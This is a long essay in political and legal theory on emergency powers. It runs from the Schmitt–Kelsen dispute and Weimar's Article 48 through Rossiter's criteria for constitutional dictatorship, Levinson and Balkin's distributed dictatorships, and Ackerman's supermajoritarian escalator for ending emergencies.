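Schmitt's main opponent was the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and sat on the country's constitutional court until 1929. Kelsen held that the state is the legal order. In his view, a rule can get its validity only from another rule, so no ruler behind the law gives it force. He concluded that jurists should abandon the concept of sovereignty in Schmitt's sense.

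*The Guardian of the Constitution*, Vinx's translation of the main texts in the dispute, explains the theory of legal hierarchy that Kelsen used. Law is made in steps. A constitution authorises a legislature to pass statutes, and a statute authorises a judge to decide a case. At each step, the lawmaker applies a higher rule and has some discretion, and the legislature differs from the judge only in having more of it. Everyone accepts that a higher court may review a judge's decision. Kelsen saw no reason to treat statutes or government acts differently, and he wanted a constitutional court with the power to annul them.

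Schmitt's argument has a gap. If every legal decision is partly free and partly bound, an emergency declaration is an unusually free decision of the same kind. A court can ask whether the right official made it, whether he used powers the constitution gives him, and whether he stopped when he should have.

In his 1931 book *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt argued that constitutional clauses are often too vague for a court to apply without controversy. Judges who struck down laws or decrees under such clauses would really be making political choices, and people would stop trusting them as judges. Since parliament had split into parties pursuing their own interests, he wanted the president to guard the constitution. His worry about judges is reasonable, but it also counts against giving the role to the president. If vague clauses make the guardian's decisions political, a president's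 decisions would be political too, and he would be judging his own decrees.

A better Schmittian reply is that a hierarchy of rules can determine which decision is lawful but cannot make anyone obey it. *Political Theology* asks how a legal system could rest on a constitution unless the constitution was already a political fact. The problem was also practical in the Weimar Republic, where the president had to carry out the judgments of the court for constitutional disputes. Kelsen was explaining what makes a decision lawful, not what makes people comply, so this reply does not refute him. But it means a court can contain an emergency only if somebody is willing to enforce its rulings against the executive.

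### Article 48 and the power to dissolve

The argument had practical consequences because of Article 48. If public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, it allowed the president to take the measures needed to restore them, with the help of the army if necessary. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven basic rights, in whole or in part:

| Article | Right |
|---|---|
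| 114 | Personal liberty |
| 115 | Inviolability of the home |
| 117 | Privacy of post, telegraph and telephone |
| 118 | Free expression |
| 123 | Assembly |
| 124 | Association |
| 153 | Property |

The president had to inform the Reichstag at once of any measure he took under Article 48, and had to withdraw it if the Reichstag asked. The article also called for a further law to settle the details. The Reichstag never passed one, and Schmitt pointed out in 1926 that its absence left the president with extremely wide powers.

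On paper, the president both declared the emergency and held the emergency powers, and a simple majority of the Reichstag could stop him. But a separate article of the constitution, Article 25, let him escape this check by dissolving the Reichstag, though only once for the same reason, and new elections could take up to sixty days.

Chancellor Heinrich Brüning used the two articles together in the summer of 1930. According to *July 1930*, part of Weimarer Republik's online chronology, the Reichstag rejected his bill to cover the budget deficit by 256 votes to 193 on 16 July, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted a modified version by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg immediately dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree on 26 July. It contained essentially the same measures and also put the budget itself into force.

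After that, the threat of dissolution was usually enough to prevent repeal. The September election had raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats did not want another. According to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, they voted in December against repealing Brüning's new austerity decrees because repeal could have led to a dissolution. The index to the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's minutes, records that the repeal motions failed by 292 votes to 254. The Reichstag could still legally repeal the decrees, but only by risking an election that many members feared more.

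Schneider's figures show how quickly decrees replaced ordinary legislation:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Reichstag statutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | A handful | 98 |
| 1931 | 42 | 34 |
| 1932 | 60 | 5 |

Schneider gives no number of decrees for 1930. The reference page *Article 48 (Weimar Constitution)* counts 109 uses of the article over the three years, which leaves about seven for 1930 if both counts use the same method. The government also came to use the article, which was about public security, to run the economy. Weimarer Republik's *September 1932* reports that decrees that month handed out tax vouchers and let employers who hired more workers cut wages for part of the working week.

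German History in Documents and Images says that the framers expected to use Article 48 only in the rarest cases. But governments had already used it heavily before Brüning. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923, and the republic returned to ordinary legislation afterwards. The difference after 1930 was that no majority in the Reichstag could agree on a government to replace the one ruling by decree. Rossiter later made Weimar one of the main cases for his own rules.

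Schmitt had already written in *Political Theology* that Article 48 gave the president unlimited power, and that only the Reichstag's control kept him from being sovereign as the French king had been after 1815. The events of July 1930 seem to support him, since Hindenburg and the Reichstag disagreed and Hindenburg prevailed. But he prevailed because Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag. Had the constitution barred dissolution during an emergency, as the French constitution now does under Article 16, the Reichstag's vote of 18 July would have stood. The episode is good evidence that a check on emergency powers fails when their holder can dismiss the body that applies it, but weaker evidence that every constitution must contain a sovereign.

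### How Schmitt read the article

Most German jurists thought that the president could suspend the seven listed rights but could not touch any other part of the constitution. Schmitt rejected this view in a 1924 essay, now the appendix to *Dictatorship*. He argued that the sentence about necessary measures and the sentence about rights came from different committees in 1919, and that the list limited only which basic rights the president could suspend, not his other measures.

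Schmitt also argued from practice. Governments had set up special courts, although Article 105 banned them and was not on the list of articles the president could suspend. In the autumn of 1923 the central government moved against left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia. An army commander stopped the Saxon parliament from meeting, and a commissioner dismissed the state's ministers. None of this was lawful on the usual reading of Article 48, yet jurists who held that reading mostly accepted it. Schmitt also cited Eugen Schiffer, a justice minister who had told the national assembly in 1920 that the president could even use poison gas against cities. Schmitt asked what it meant to say that a president with that power needed special permission to ban a newspaper.

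This is a good criticism of his colleagues, who were defending a limit that they did not apply. It does not show that Schmitt's wider reading was right, because they could also have been consistent by condemning the government's actions in Saxony. Even on that reading, Schmitt held that the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it, and that Article 48 itself presupposed a minimum of institutions that had to survive. In 1924, at least, he was still describing a commissarial dictator.

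*From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2013) argues that Schmitt did not keep to this position. In its account, he first separated dictatorship from Caesarism, the personal rule of a popular leader, then merged the two more and more openly during the Weimar years.

### The takeover of Prussia

On 20 July 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the Social Democratic-led government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. According to Vinx, the decree claimed that the takeover was necessary to restore order, and there had been deadly clashes in the Prussian town of Altona a few days before. But Papen's government had helped to cause the violence by lifting a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. The government's real aim was to take Prussia's administration and police away from the Social Democrats and to win the Nazis' toleration.

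Prussia went to court rather than resist by force. The case was heard by the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal for disputes between the central government and the states. Schmitt appeared as counsel for the central government and argued that the court should not review the substance of the president's decree. On 25 October the judges ruled partly for each side. They found that Prussia had not violated its duties, and that the central government could not permanently depose Prussia's ministers or absorb all their powers. But they let Papen's commissioners temporarily keep control of the Prussian administration, as a measure to protect public security.

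The ruling pleased neither theorist, as The New Rambler's *Guarding the Guardians* observes. Schmitt thought the judges had gone too far by reviewing the decree. Kelsen thought they had failed to annul a decree they seemed to regard as unconstitutional because they deferred too much to the president, who would have had to carry out their judgment.

Both of them could claim some support from the case. The judges did what Schmitt said judges could not sensibly do, and they used his own distinction, allowing a temporary measure to restore order but refusing a permanent change to the constitution. But the men removed from office in July did not regain control of the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia. Joseph Goebbels joked that Papen had purged Prussia so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do.

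The case also shows a problem with letting one person decide what counts as an emergency. Papen's government helped create the disorder that it then cited as an emergency. Someone who thinks declarations must meet a standard can call this an abuse, but that is harder for Schmitt because he defines the sovereign as whoever definitively decides when public order is disturbed. A highest court's ruling can be final and still be incorrect, but Schmitt's theory provides no basis for calling a final decision on the exception legally wrong.

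### Schmitt and the Nazi regime

Schmitt did not support the Nazis before 1933. In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), he warned that a party hostile to the constitution could win power legally and then, in Schwab's paraphrase, close the door behind it. He wanted to deny such parties an equal chance to compete, and he looked to Hindenburg to use his full powers to save the state.

The Nazis took power much as Schmitt had feared. According to the Bundestag, Hitler had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag on 1 February 1933, as earlier chancellors had done. After a fire destroyed the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree on 28 February that suspended basic rights under Article 48. Morsey calls this decree the foundation of a permanent state of exception and the real basic law of the Third Reich. On 23 March the Reichstag passed a new Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws for four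 years, including ones that departed from the constitution. Schneider quotes cabinet minutes in which Göring suggests throwing some Social Democrats out of the chamber if the two-thirds majority is in doubt. Schneider estimates that the Act's second reading took three minutes and its third took one.

The Nazis' eagerness for this vote counts somewhat against Schmitt's view that a sovereign does not need legal recognition. They already had the fire decree and controlled the police and the streets, yet they still wanted a statute. Goebbels wrote in his diary that they were now masters of the Reich under the constitution as well. A follower of Schmitt could answer that the statute only made a decision already taken look legal, but the Nazis evidently valued that appearance.

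Schmitt sided with the Nazi regime in 1933. He defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, campaigned to purge German law of Jewish influence and became known as the regime's "Crown Jurist", until rivals pushed him out of his leading position in 1936. When he reissued *Political Theology*, with a preface dated November 1933, he cut favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish. Schwab says the cuts do not affect the argument. In the preface, however, Schmitt adjusts the theory by warning that someone who focuses only on the moment of decision may miss the lasting content of a great political movement. He also links different types of legal thought to state, movement and people, the three parts of his scheme for a one-party state.

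Scholars disagree about how much Schmitt's earlier theory had to do with his later politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schwab and Joseph Bendersky blame ambition and opportunism, while David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman see continuity with his attack on liberal law. The encyclopedia considers the case for continuity strong, and also points to his antisemitism. Schmitt's conduct cannot show that his argument about rules and emergencies is invalid, and the argument has gaps regardless of what he did. But the theory left him without a legal objection to a ruler who claimed to decide for the whole people. *Order, Crisis, and Redemption* (2023) compares the result to an autoimmune disease, because measures meant to protect an order destroy it.

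Schmitt's practical proposal held up less well than his diagnosis. He had seen that a hostile party could use the constitution to destroy it, and how much depended on the president. But he trusted the president to be the constitution's guardian, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler, dissolved the Reichstag for him and signed the decree of 28 February.

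## Rossiter's rules for starting, using and ending emergency rule

In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Clinton Rossiter compared emergencies in Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He agreed that Article 48 had helped to destroy the German republic. But Britain and the United States had also given their governments enormous powers in wartime and remained democracies. Rossiter concluded that a democracy in serious danger will concentrate power whether or not its citizens approve, so they should learn to regulate how this is done.

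Rossiter argues that a government which divides power, respects civil liberties and settles matters by debate suits peaceful times but is often too slow for a great crisis. He concludes that it must change temporarily, which always means more power for the government and fewer rights for the people. In his view, the only legitimate purpose of this change is to end the crisis and restore normal times.

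Rossiter recognised war, rebellion and economic depression as the main crises that could justify emergency rule. Against a rebellion or an invasion, a government can impose martial rule, under which a military commander governs civilians. In a depression, the legislature can hand some of its lawmaking power to the executive, often through an enabling act. A government fighting a total war may do both, and may also postpone elections and conscript labour.

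Rossiter called all of these constitutional dictatorship, and admitted it was a "rag-bag phrase". It covers the Roman dictator, who could have citizens executed, and the officials who told an American barkeeper in 1944 to charge no more for whiskey than in 1942. He complained that Schmitt lumped together the Roman dictator, Lincoln and Wallenstein, a general of the Thirty Years' War, under commissarial dictatorship, but his own category is at least as broad. In a 1962 preface, he regretted the confusion and said he would probably now keep the term for martial law and the state of siege, its continental European equivalent.

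### The evidence

Rossiter used the Roman dictatorship as a "moral yardstick" for the modern cases. He called his choice of four large democracies "rather arbitrary". He had planned to write only about Britain, France and the United States, and added Germany about halfway through because he could not ignore Article 48. He gave the most space to the United States, with 108 pages, including his conclusions, against 45 for Germany. He generally describes the law first and then what governments did with it. For example, one chapter on France explains the state of siege, and the next follows its use in the First World War.

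Rossiter's main example is the American government during the Second World War. Congress let the executive control prices. Franklin Roosevelt disregarded several statutes to send Britain fifty destroyers. The army governed Hawaii, seized the retailer Montgomery Ward and removed tens of thousands of American citizens, most of them of Japanese descent, from their homes on the Pacific coast. Rossiter concedes that there may have been "individual injustices", but concludes that the country fought a total war and was still a democracy afterwards.

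The British and American cases show that a democracy can use extraordinary powers and survive, but they are weaker evidence that the powers saved it. All four of Rossiter's modern countries used emergency powers, so the comparison includes no democracy that faced a similar crisis and refused them. France also complicates his argument, because in July 1940, after its army's defeat, the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain the power to write a new constitution, and he ended the republic.

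Rossiter also weakened his own American evidence by writing that, compared with the European cases, "constitutional dictatorship in the United States" was hardly more than a figure of speech. Dean (2002), in *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency*, calls the phrase "convenient hyperbole". If American emergency rule was mild, the country's safe return from it is weak evidence that a country can return safely from harsher kinds. Rossiter's test is also whether the institutions survived, so a government can pass it after locking up thousands of innocent people.

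### The eleven criteria

Rossiter offered eleven criteria by which a free people could judge any use of emergency powers. He did not expect any government to meet all of them perfectly, but he thought a government that completely ignored even one was disregarding the principles of democracy.

Rossiter's first rule is that no government should resort to emergency rule unless it is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitution. He relied on the legislature to enforce this and put the burden of proof on whoever asks for emergency powers. He had found that executives usually request more than they need and that courts cannot stop them.

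Rossiter held that the decision to start emergency rule should never belong to the person who will hold the powers. He thought the French state of siege came closest to meeting this rule, because the legislature declared it and the executive used it. In the United States, the president alone proclaimed most of the emergencies that activated his statutory powers. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had suggested that there might have been no crisis in 1933 if Roosevelt had had to appoint someone else to deal with it. The legislature is again the natural body to enforce the rule, but Rossiter doubted that it would decide independently when the executive's party held a disciplined majority.

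A government should also arrange how emergency rule will end before it begins, preferably by setting a time limit. Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920 set the limit at one month. Such limits work only if the legislature keeps enough power to stop whoever holds the emergency powers.

The next criterion, which applies both before and during the emergency, is that every use of the powers should have a basis in the constitution or in statute. Rossiter does not say who in particular should enforce this. He thought that officials would break the law and weaken respect for it if it made no provision for emergencies. He also thought that if the law provided for them too freely, governments would turn to emergency powers for every difficult problem, as they did in Germany.

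Three criteria govern the use of the powers:

- **No excess.** A government should not suspend a right or change a procedure more than the crisis requires. Rossiter wanted the legislature to sit continuously through any long emergency, because he thought it alone could turn his criteria into effective limits.
- **Nothing permanent.** Only the legislature should make lasting changes to the law. Once the crisis has passed, the ordinary courts should review the sentences of any special courts.
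- **Shared government.** Every group that supports the constitution should have a part in running the emergency. Parliaments in Germany, France and Britain enforced this by insisting on a coalition or non-party cabinet before they passed an enabling act. In a country with a president, Rossiter thought it was mostly "a pious hope".

The remaining four rules concern the end of emergency rule. Officials must answer for what they did, but only after the danger has passed. Courts, legislators and voters are to judge them, and Rossiter wanted elections to go ahead on schedule if at all possible. He expected the judges to accept a plea of necessity almost every time, but he wanted severe punishment for officials who abused their powers.

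Rossiter holds that Congress or Parliament, not whoever holds emergency powers, should decide when the emergency is over. Emergency rule should not outlast the crisis, and the country should then return as completely as possible to its earlier form of government. Rossiter names nobody to enforce these last two rules. He recommends the story of Cincinnatus as required reading for officials, and accepts that every emergency leaves a democracy slightly more autocratic.

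### Lincoln and the criteria

Rossiter called Lincoln the greatest of constitutional dictators. After Southern forces attacked Fort Sumter on 12 April 1861, Lincoln called Congress to meet, but not until 4 July. In the eleven weeks before it met, he blockaded the southern ports, enlarged the army and navy beyond their legal limits, took on public debt and paid public money to people not legally authorised to receive it. On 27 April, after mobs in Baltimore had interfered with troop trains, he allowed the army to suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that the president had no authority to do this, but Lincoln disregarded the ruling.

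Rossiter mentions Lincoln under only a few of the criteria. The wider record of the war suggests these results for all eleven:

| Criterion | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to save the state | Lincoln faced an armed rebellion | Yes |
| Holder does not start it | Lincoln decided alone | No |
| End arranged in advance | The blockade and the suspension had no end date | No |
| Legal basis | Lincoln knowingly went beyond the Constitution and statutes | No |
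| No excess | Congress did not sit for eleven weeks, and the army detained civilians without trial | Doubtful |
| Nothing permanent | Lincoln proclaimed the emancipation of slaves in rebel areas | No |
| Shared government | A few Democrats took senior posts as the war went on | Partly |
| Officials answer afterwards | Lincoln explained himself to Congress in July 1861 and faced the voters in 1864 | Largely |
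| Holder does not end it | Lincoln's successor, Andrew Johnson, proclaimed the end of the rebellion | No |
| No longer than the crisis | The army kept Lambdin Milligan in custody for about a year after the main Confederate surrender | Partly |
| Return to earlier government | Ordinary government resumed, with a stronger presidency and weaker states | Partly |

Rossiter excuses two of these failures. He says Lincoln had "no alternative" to appointing himself. This is convincing for the first days, when Washington was nearly cut off, but less so for June, since Lincoln had chosen the date on which Congress would meet. On emancipation, Rossiter argues that a leader may take a permanent step if the crisis requires it, provided the leader admits what he is doing and the people or their representatives later approve. The Thirteenth Amendment supplied that approval in 1865.

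Lincoln is the theory's best example, yet he fails about half of its criteria, which is awkward for the theory. Rossiter says that complete disregard of any single criterion is undemocratic, and Lincoln completely disregarded the one against appointing oneself. He does well if the criteria are read as a list of things a leader must explain, since he explained a good deal of what he did, but that reading is hard to square with Rossiter's statement.

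A deeper inconsistency is that Rossiter wants every emergency measure to have a legal basis, yet also wants the president to keep an ultimate authority to take "unconstitutional action" in moments of extreme danger. Gross's later model avoids this problem by treating such action as plainly illegal.

Britain in 1940 met Rossiter's criteria more closely. Parliament had granted the main emergency powers by statute in 1939, extended them in 1940, and continued to sit. Labour and the Liberals joined Winston Churchill's coalition. The clearest departure from the criteria was that Parliament extended its own term, delaying the general election until 1945, which Rossiter thought excusable. He considered emergency rule by a cabinet easier to establish and more trustworthy than emergency rule by a president, because a cabinet and its legislature normally work together.

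### Can the criteria bind anyone?

The main objection to Rossiter is that his criteria are advice to the person they are supposed to restrain. A president is usually the first to decide whether a measure is necessary. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general, later said when discussing the internment of Japanese Americans that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President". If so, Rossiter's criteria are unlikely to restrain a president either. Rossiter conceded part of this in 1962, when he wrote that his book paid too much attention to law and not enough to how people and societies behave in a crisis.

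The best defense of Rossiter's criteria is that he wrote them for citizens and legislators, who can turn several of them into law. Czechoslovakia's constitution before 1939 had similar rules. When parliament was not sitting, a committee of twenty-four legislators could issue emergency measures, but only if the cabinet recommended them and the president approved. Parliament and the courts could review the measures.

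Rossiter proposed that a US president should be able to declare an emergency only provisionally. Congress would vote on the declaration at once, and the president would need a majority to keep it in force. Congress alone would decide when the emergency ended. This is stricter than the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which a declaration stands unless opponents assemble enough votes to end it.

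This reply works well for rules about who decides and when powers lapse, because anyone can see whether Congress has voted or a date has passed. It works badly for the rules against unnecessary or excessive measures, because applying them takes judgement and the executive usually has the best information. It also depends on a legislature that is willing to act. Rossiter insisted that the legislature remain in session because he thought the Reichstag's continued absence had permitted the abuse of Article 48.

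Rossiter wrote that American constitutional dictatorship had to become "more constitutional and more dictatorial", and his other proposals would have strengthened both Congress and the president. He wanted Congress to review all existing emergency statutes and keep only the useful ones. He also wanted a permanent office to plan for emergencies. He proposed new peacetime powers to deal with major strikes, including the power to seize coal mines, telephones and railways. He was undecided about a federal code of martial law.

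Sixty-five years after Rossiter's book appeared, the law professor David Rudenstine returned to it in *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (Rudenstine, 2013). The title links the book to the "imperial presidency", the usual name for a presidency that has outgrown its constitutional limits. Rossiter's text gives good grounds for the link. He wrote that the president's inherent emergency power "should be left intact and untrammeled", even though he knew it was a potential threat. He trusted Congress and the voters to watch for abuse, although he described Congress's wartime investigations as political, aimless or beside the point.

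### The atomic age

Rossiter finished the book less than three years after Hiroshima, and he expected more emergencies. He thought the use of emergency powers might become "the rule and not the exception" in the atomic age. He did not believe martial law could save the country from an atomic attack, but he thought it might be "the only glue available" for putting the pieces together afterwards. In his view, Americans would have to accept a permanently powerful government and concentrate on making it responsible.

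This prediction is a serious problem for Rossiter's own theory. In that theory, emergency powers are legitimate because they restore normal times, and four of the eleven criteria concern what happens when the crisis is over. If emergencies become the rule, there may be no normal times to restore. William Quirk, a law professor, raised this problem in November 2001 in his introduction to a new edition of Rossiter's book. American leaders were saying that the war on terrorism would last indefinitely, and Quirk concluded that an open-ended emergency could not meet most of the criteria.

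The following year, John Dean, a former White House counsel, urged Congress to revise and codify emergency law before another attack, because fear and anger afterwards would make bad decisions more likely. Congress had hurriedly passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, although, according to Dean, both parties had earlier rejected most of its contents. Following his advice would improve the way a government enters an emergency, but it would not help much with an emergency that has no recognisable end.

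Rossiter later relied less on rules. In an article written a few years after the book, which Quirk quotes, he said that "political maturity, not paper" had made the American system work and would have to save it. That may be true, but it is much harder to arrange for political maturity in advance than to set a thirty-day limit.

### Emergency power without an emergency

The American law professors Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin think that dictatorial power has already become part of ordinary American government. Their *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010) shares Rossiter's title but defines the term differently. For them, a constitutional dictatorship exists when a constitutional system lets a person or institution make binding rules and decisions, and apply them to particular cases, "unhindered by timely legal checks".

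The word "timely" matters because if a court rules for a quarantined traveller a year after the quarantine ended, the ruling comes too late to check the official who ordered it. Rossiter also considered it essential that the power be temporary and that its purpose be to restore normal government, but this definition requires neither. A permanent agency can therefore be a dictatorship in this sense, within its own field.

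Levinson and Balkin describe a pattern in which a president announces a crisis and asks Congress for new authority. Congress grants it by statute and rarely repeals it, so the power is "banked away" for later presidents, who may use it for quite different purposes. Rossiter had already observed in 1948 that most of the president's statutory emergency powers were left over from earlier crises. Because Congress keeps widening what the law allows, presidents don't need to claim a right to break it, as Lincoln did. The powers therefore have the legal basis Rossiter required, but they outlast the crisis, which violates his rule that nothing be permanent.

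Levinson (2020), in *"Constitutional Dictatorship" and the Iron Cage of the U.S. Constitution*, calls Rossiter's book the most important one on the American political system in seventy years, partly because it criticizes presidents who declare emergencies with little restraint. He was writing just after Donald Trump had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. That example fits the later definition better than it fits Rossiter's criticism. Trump did not have to declare an emergency to order the strike, so a rule about who may declare one would not have stopped him, but no court could have reviewed the order in time.

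Levinson and Balkin also argue that this kind of power no longer belongs to the president alone. They describe "distributed dictatorships", in which agencies and officials each hold practically unreviewable power in their own area of expertise. Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the 2008 financial crisis and the power of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to impose quarantines.

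One clear advantage of spreading power in this way is that a central banker who can rescue a bank overnight cannot also command the army. But it makes the Roman safeguards hard to apply. Those safeguards applied to a single dictator whose task was known and whose resignation was public, whereas an agency may use standing powers for years without anyone declaring a beginning or an end.

"Dictatorship" is a strong word for agencies that Congress can abolish and courts can overrule. The CDC's response to COVID-19 gives some support to both sides of that argument. It banned many evictions nationwide in September 2020, and the Supreme Court stopped the ban in August 2021, ruling that the agency had probably exceeded its authority. The court did check the agency, but only after the ban had been in force for almost a year, with one short gap.

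Levinson and Balkin generally advise designing the structure of emergency power in advance, even though nobody can foresee the emergencies. They have discussed a vote of no confidence, which would let Congress remove a president without waiting for the next election or proving a crime. Britain used something close to this in May 1940, after a failed military campaign in Norway. Neville Chamberlain's government won a vote in the House of Commons, but so many of his own party voted against him or stayed away that he resigned two days later. Such a vote works only if a leader's party is prepared to turn against him. A president with fervent supporters might survive the vote, or lose it and come back stronger from the election that followed.

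## Ackerman's rising majorities as a time limit

Rossiter thought a president should need a majority of Congress to keep an emergency in force. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepts a simple majority at first, but he thinks a government could keep winning such votes indefinitely. Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", each renewal needs a larger majority than the last, until just over a fifth of the legislature can end the emergency by voting against renewal.

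### Neither war nor crime

Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorism. Writing in early 2004, he expected more attacks like those of 11 September 2001. He thought war and crime, the two legal categories Americans were using for such attacks, both fit badly.

Wars are fought between states, and they end. Nobody can sign a surrender on behalf of terrorism, so a wartime power to detain suspects might never lapse. It could also reach more people. During the Second World War, the American government could hold a captured member of the German army without an ordinary trial, but this threatened few others because few people belonged to that army, whereas officials can suspect anyone of helping al-Qaeda. Ackerman's example is Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom the Bush administration was holding indefinitely in a navy prison as an "enemy combatant".

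Criminal law has coped with dangerous conspiracies such as the Mafia and Communist cells with links to Soviet military intelligence. But Mafia bosses are usually content to let elected officials govern. A large terrorist attack openly challenges the government and makes citizens doubt that it can protect them. Ackerman thinks ordinary criminal procedure works only while people are confident that it can.

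He therefore proposes a temporary state of emergency to reassure the public by showing that the government is acting. The traditional argument for emergency powers is that an invasion or a coup could destroy the state, which makes any limit on the government seem dispensable. Ackerman accepts that terrorists might one day kill hundreds of thousands of people, but he doubts that they could replace the government of an established democracy. He expects the state to survive and worries that politicians will use the panic to restrict liberty permanently, so he argues that emergency powers should end once they have reassured the public.

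The emergency powers are meant partly to reassure the public, but *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004), a reply to his critics, puts more weight on preventing a second attack. Ackerman reasons that competent terrorists will plan several attacks before they carry out the first, because it is much harder to move people and weapons once a country is on alert. Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, went on to plan the simultaneous bombing of eleven airliners. After a surprise attack, the security services have only lists of people they vaguely suspect. If they detain everyone on the lists for a few weeks, they will hold many innocent people, but they may also catch the few who are planning another attack.

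### The escalator in a legislature of 100 seats

Under Ackerman's proposal, a president who declares an emergency after a terrorist attack can use emergency powers alone for one week, or for two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. The declaration then lapses unless a majority of the legislature approves it for another two or three months. Each later extension lasts two months. The first needs 60 percent of the votes, the second 70 percent, and every one after that 80 percent.

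| Time since the declaration | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | None | None | The president acts alone |
| 1 week | 51 | 50 | 99–1, continues |
| About 2 months | 60 | 41 | 90–10, continues |
| About 4 months | 70 | 31 | 84–16, continues |
| About 6 months | 80 | 21 | 79–21, lapses |

The first and last votes in the example are Ackerman's own, and the two between them are illustrations. At six months, 79 members want the emergency to continue and 21 do not, so it ends because 80 votes are needed. If one opponent switched, the emergency would run for two more months, and the government would then need 80 votes again. A recess at the start and a three-month first approval would delay the last vote in the table to about seven and a half months. Ackerman expects nearly all emergencies to end within six to eight months.

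Ackerman starts with a low threshold because he does not think legislators will oppose a president days after a massacre. A legislator who votes no at that point takes a political risk in a vote the government will win anyway. If she votes yes once or twice, she can say some months later that she has supported the president but that the danger has eased, and by then the higher threshold makes her vote count for more.

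The higher thresholds also give a president who will need opposition votes in four months a reason to use the powers sparingly now. A governing party finds it harder to campaign as the country's only protector if its opponents have consented to the emergency. Legislators who represent an ethnic or religious minority can more easily block an emergency that falls mainly on their voters. Ackerman thinks this would help more in Europe than in the United States, because Europe's Arab and Muslim minorities are larger.

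The Roman dictatorship inspired Ackerman's reliance on political checks, but he doesn't copy its fixed term. Poland's constitution does set a fixed limit. The president can declare an emergency for ninety days, and the lower house can extend it only once, for sixty more. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end even if the attacks continue, which invites the government to break the law. His escalator of rising majorities has no end date, so an emergency can continue for as long as four-fifths of the legislature think it necessary.

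A president might try to escape the escalator by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next morning. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes in a footnote that after a lapse, the majority needed for a new emergency should fall only as fast as it rose. A government that has just failed to get 80 percent would need 80 percent for a new emergency during the next two months, then 70, and so on. But the government would also need 80 percent to declare an emergency if a real second attack came a week after the lapse. It would probably get the votes, but just over a fifth of the members could block the declaration.

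South Africa had already adopted a short version of the escalator. Its National Assembly can approve an emergency by a simple majority, for 21 days at first and then for up to three months, but each further extension needs 60 percent of all members. Ackerman calls this a breakthrough but points out its weakness. After the 1999 election, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes.

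### Information, compensation and judges

A government that needs opposition votes has a strong reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose one of them. The executive would have to show the committees every document immediately, and the committees would decide how much to publish. They would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. In a country like the United States, "opposition" means the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress.

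Detention is the power that concerns Ackerman most. During an emergency, the security services could hold people for forty-five or sixty days on weaker evidence than an arrest normally requires. This limit would apply to each detainee, however long the emergency lasted. Soon after the arrest, a prosecutor would have to state the grounds to a judge, though the detainee could not yet dispute them. At the end of the period, the government would have to produce solid evidence or release the prisoner, and it could not rearrest the same person under the emergency powers.

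Everyone held by mistake would receive compensation from the security services' own budget. Ackerman hopes the cost will encourage the services to look for mistakes instead of detaining more people. The American record on compensation is poor. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. Ackerman calculates that, after allowing for interest, this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year detention.

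Ackerman gives judges a smaller role than most civil libertarians would like. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast, and American lawyers spent decades repudiating the decision. Ackerman thinks this slow correction can work if a country has one or two great crises in a lifetime. If attacks come every few years, he argues, judges will set new bad precedents before they have repudiated the old ones. He would have judges leave the decision to declare an emergency to the legislature, except in the most egregious cases.

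Once the emergency has lapsed, however, Ackerman relies heavily on judges. Suppose the government needs 80 votes out of 100 to extend the emergency but gets only 75, and the president announces that it will continue anyway. A court can tell that this is illegal by counting the votes, without assessing secret intelligence. Ackerman would also require courts to start hearing detainees' petitions as soon as an emergency lapses. Prison officials across the country would then have to choose between the president and the constitution, and he hopes that at least some would hand their prisoners over to the judges.

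Other limits apply from the beginning. The government may never torture detainees, and regular visits from lawyers are meant to prevent this. It may not censor the press or political opponents, or change the basic laws on how the branches of government work. It cannot declare an emergency until an attack has killed large numbers of people and threatens to lead to more. A warning from the intelligence services is not enough, because they always report serious threats. Ackerman had in mind India, where Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975 after a court found her guilty of breaking election law.

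### The National Emergencies Act and the border wall

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by contrast, the president can keep an emergency going unless Congress ends it, which takes a two-thirds vote in both houses if the president objects. According to Ackerman, the Act's other safeguards had failed by 2004. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but neither had ever done so, and the courts offered no remedy. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a published notice and a message to Congress. The emergency over Iran was twenty-two years old when George W. Bush renewed it in November 2001.

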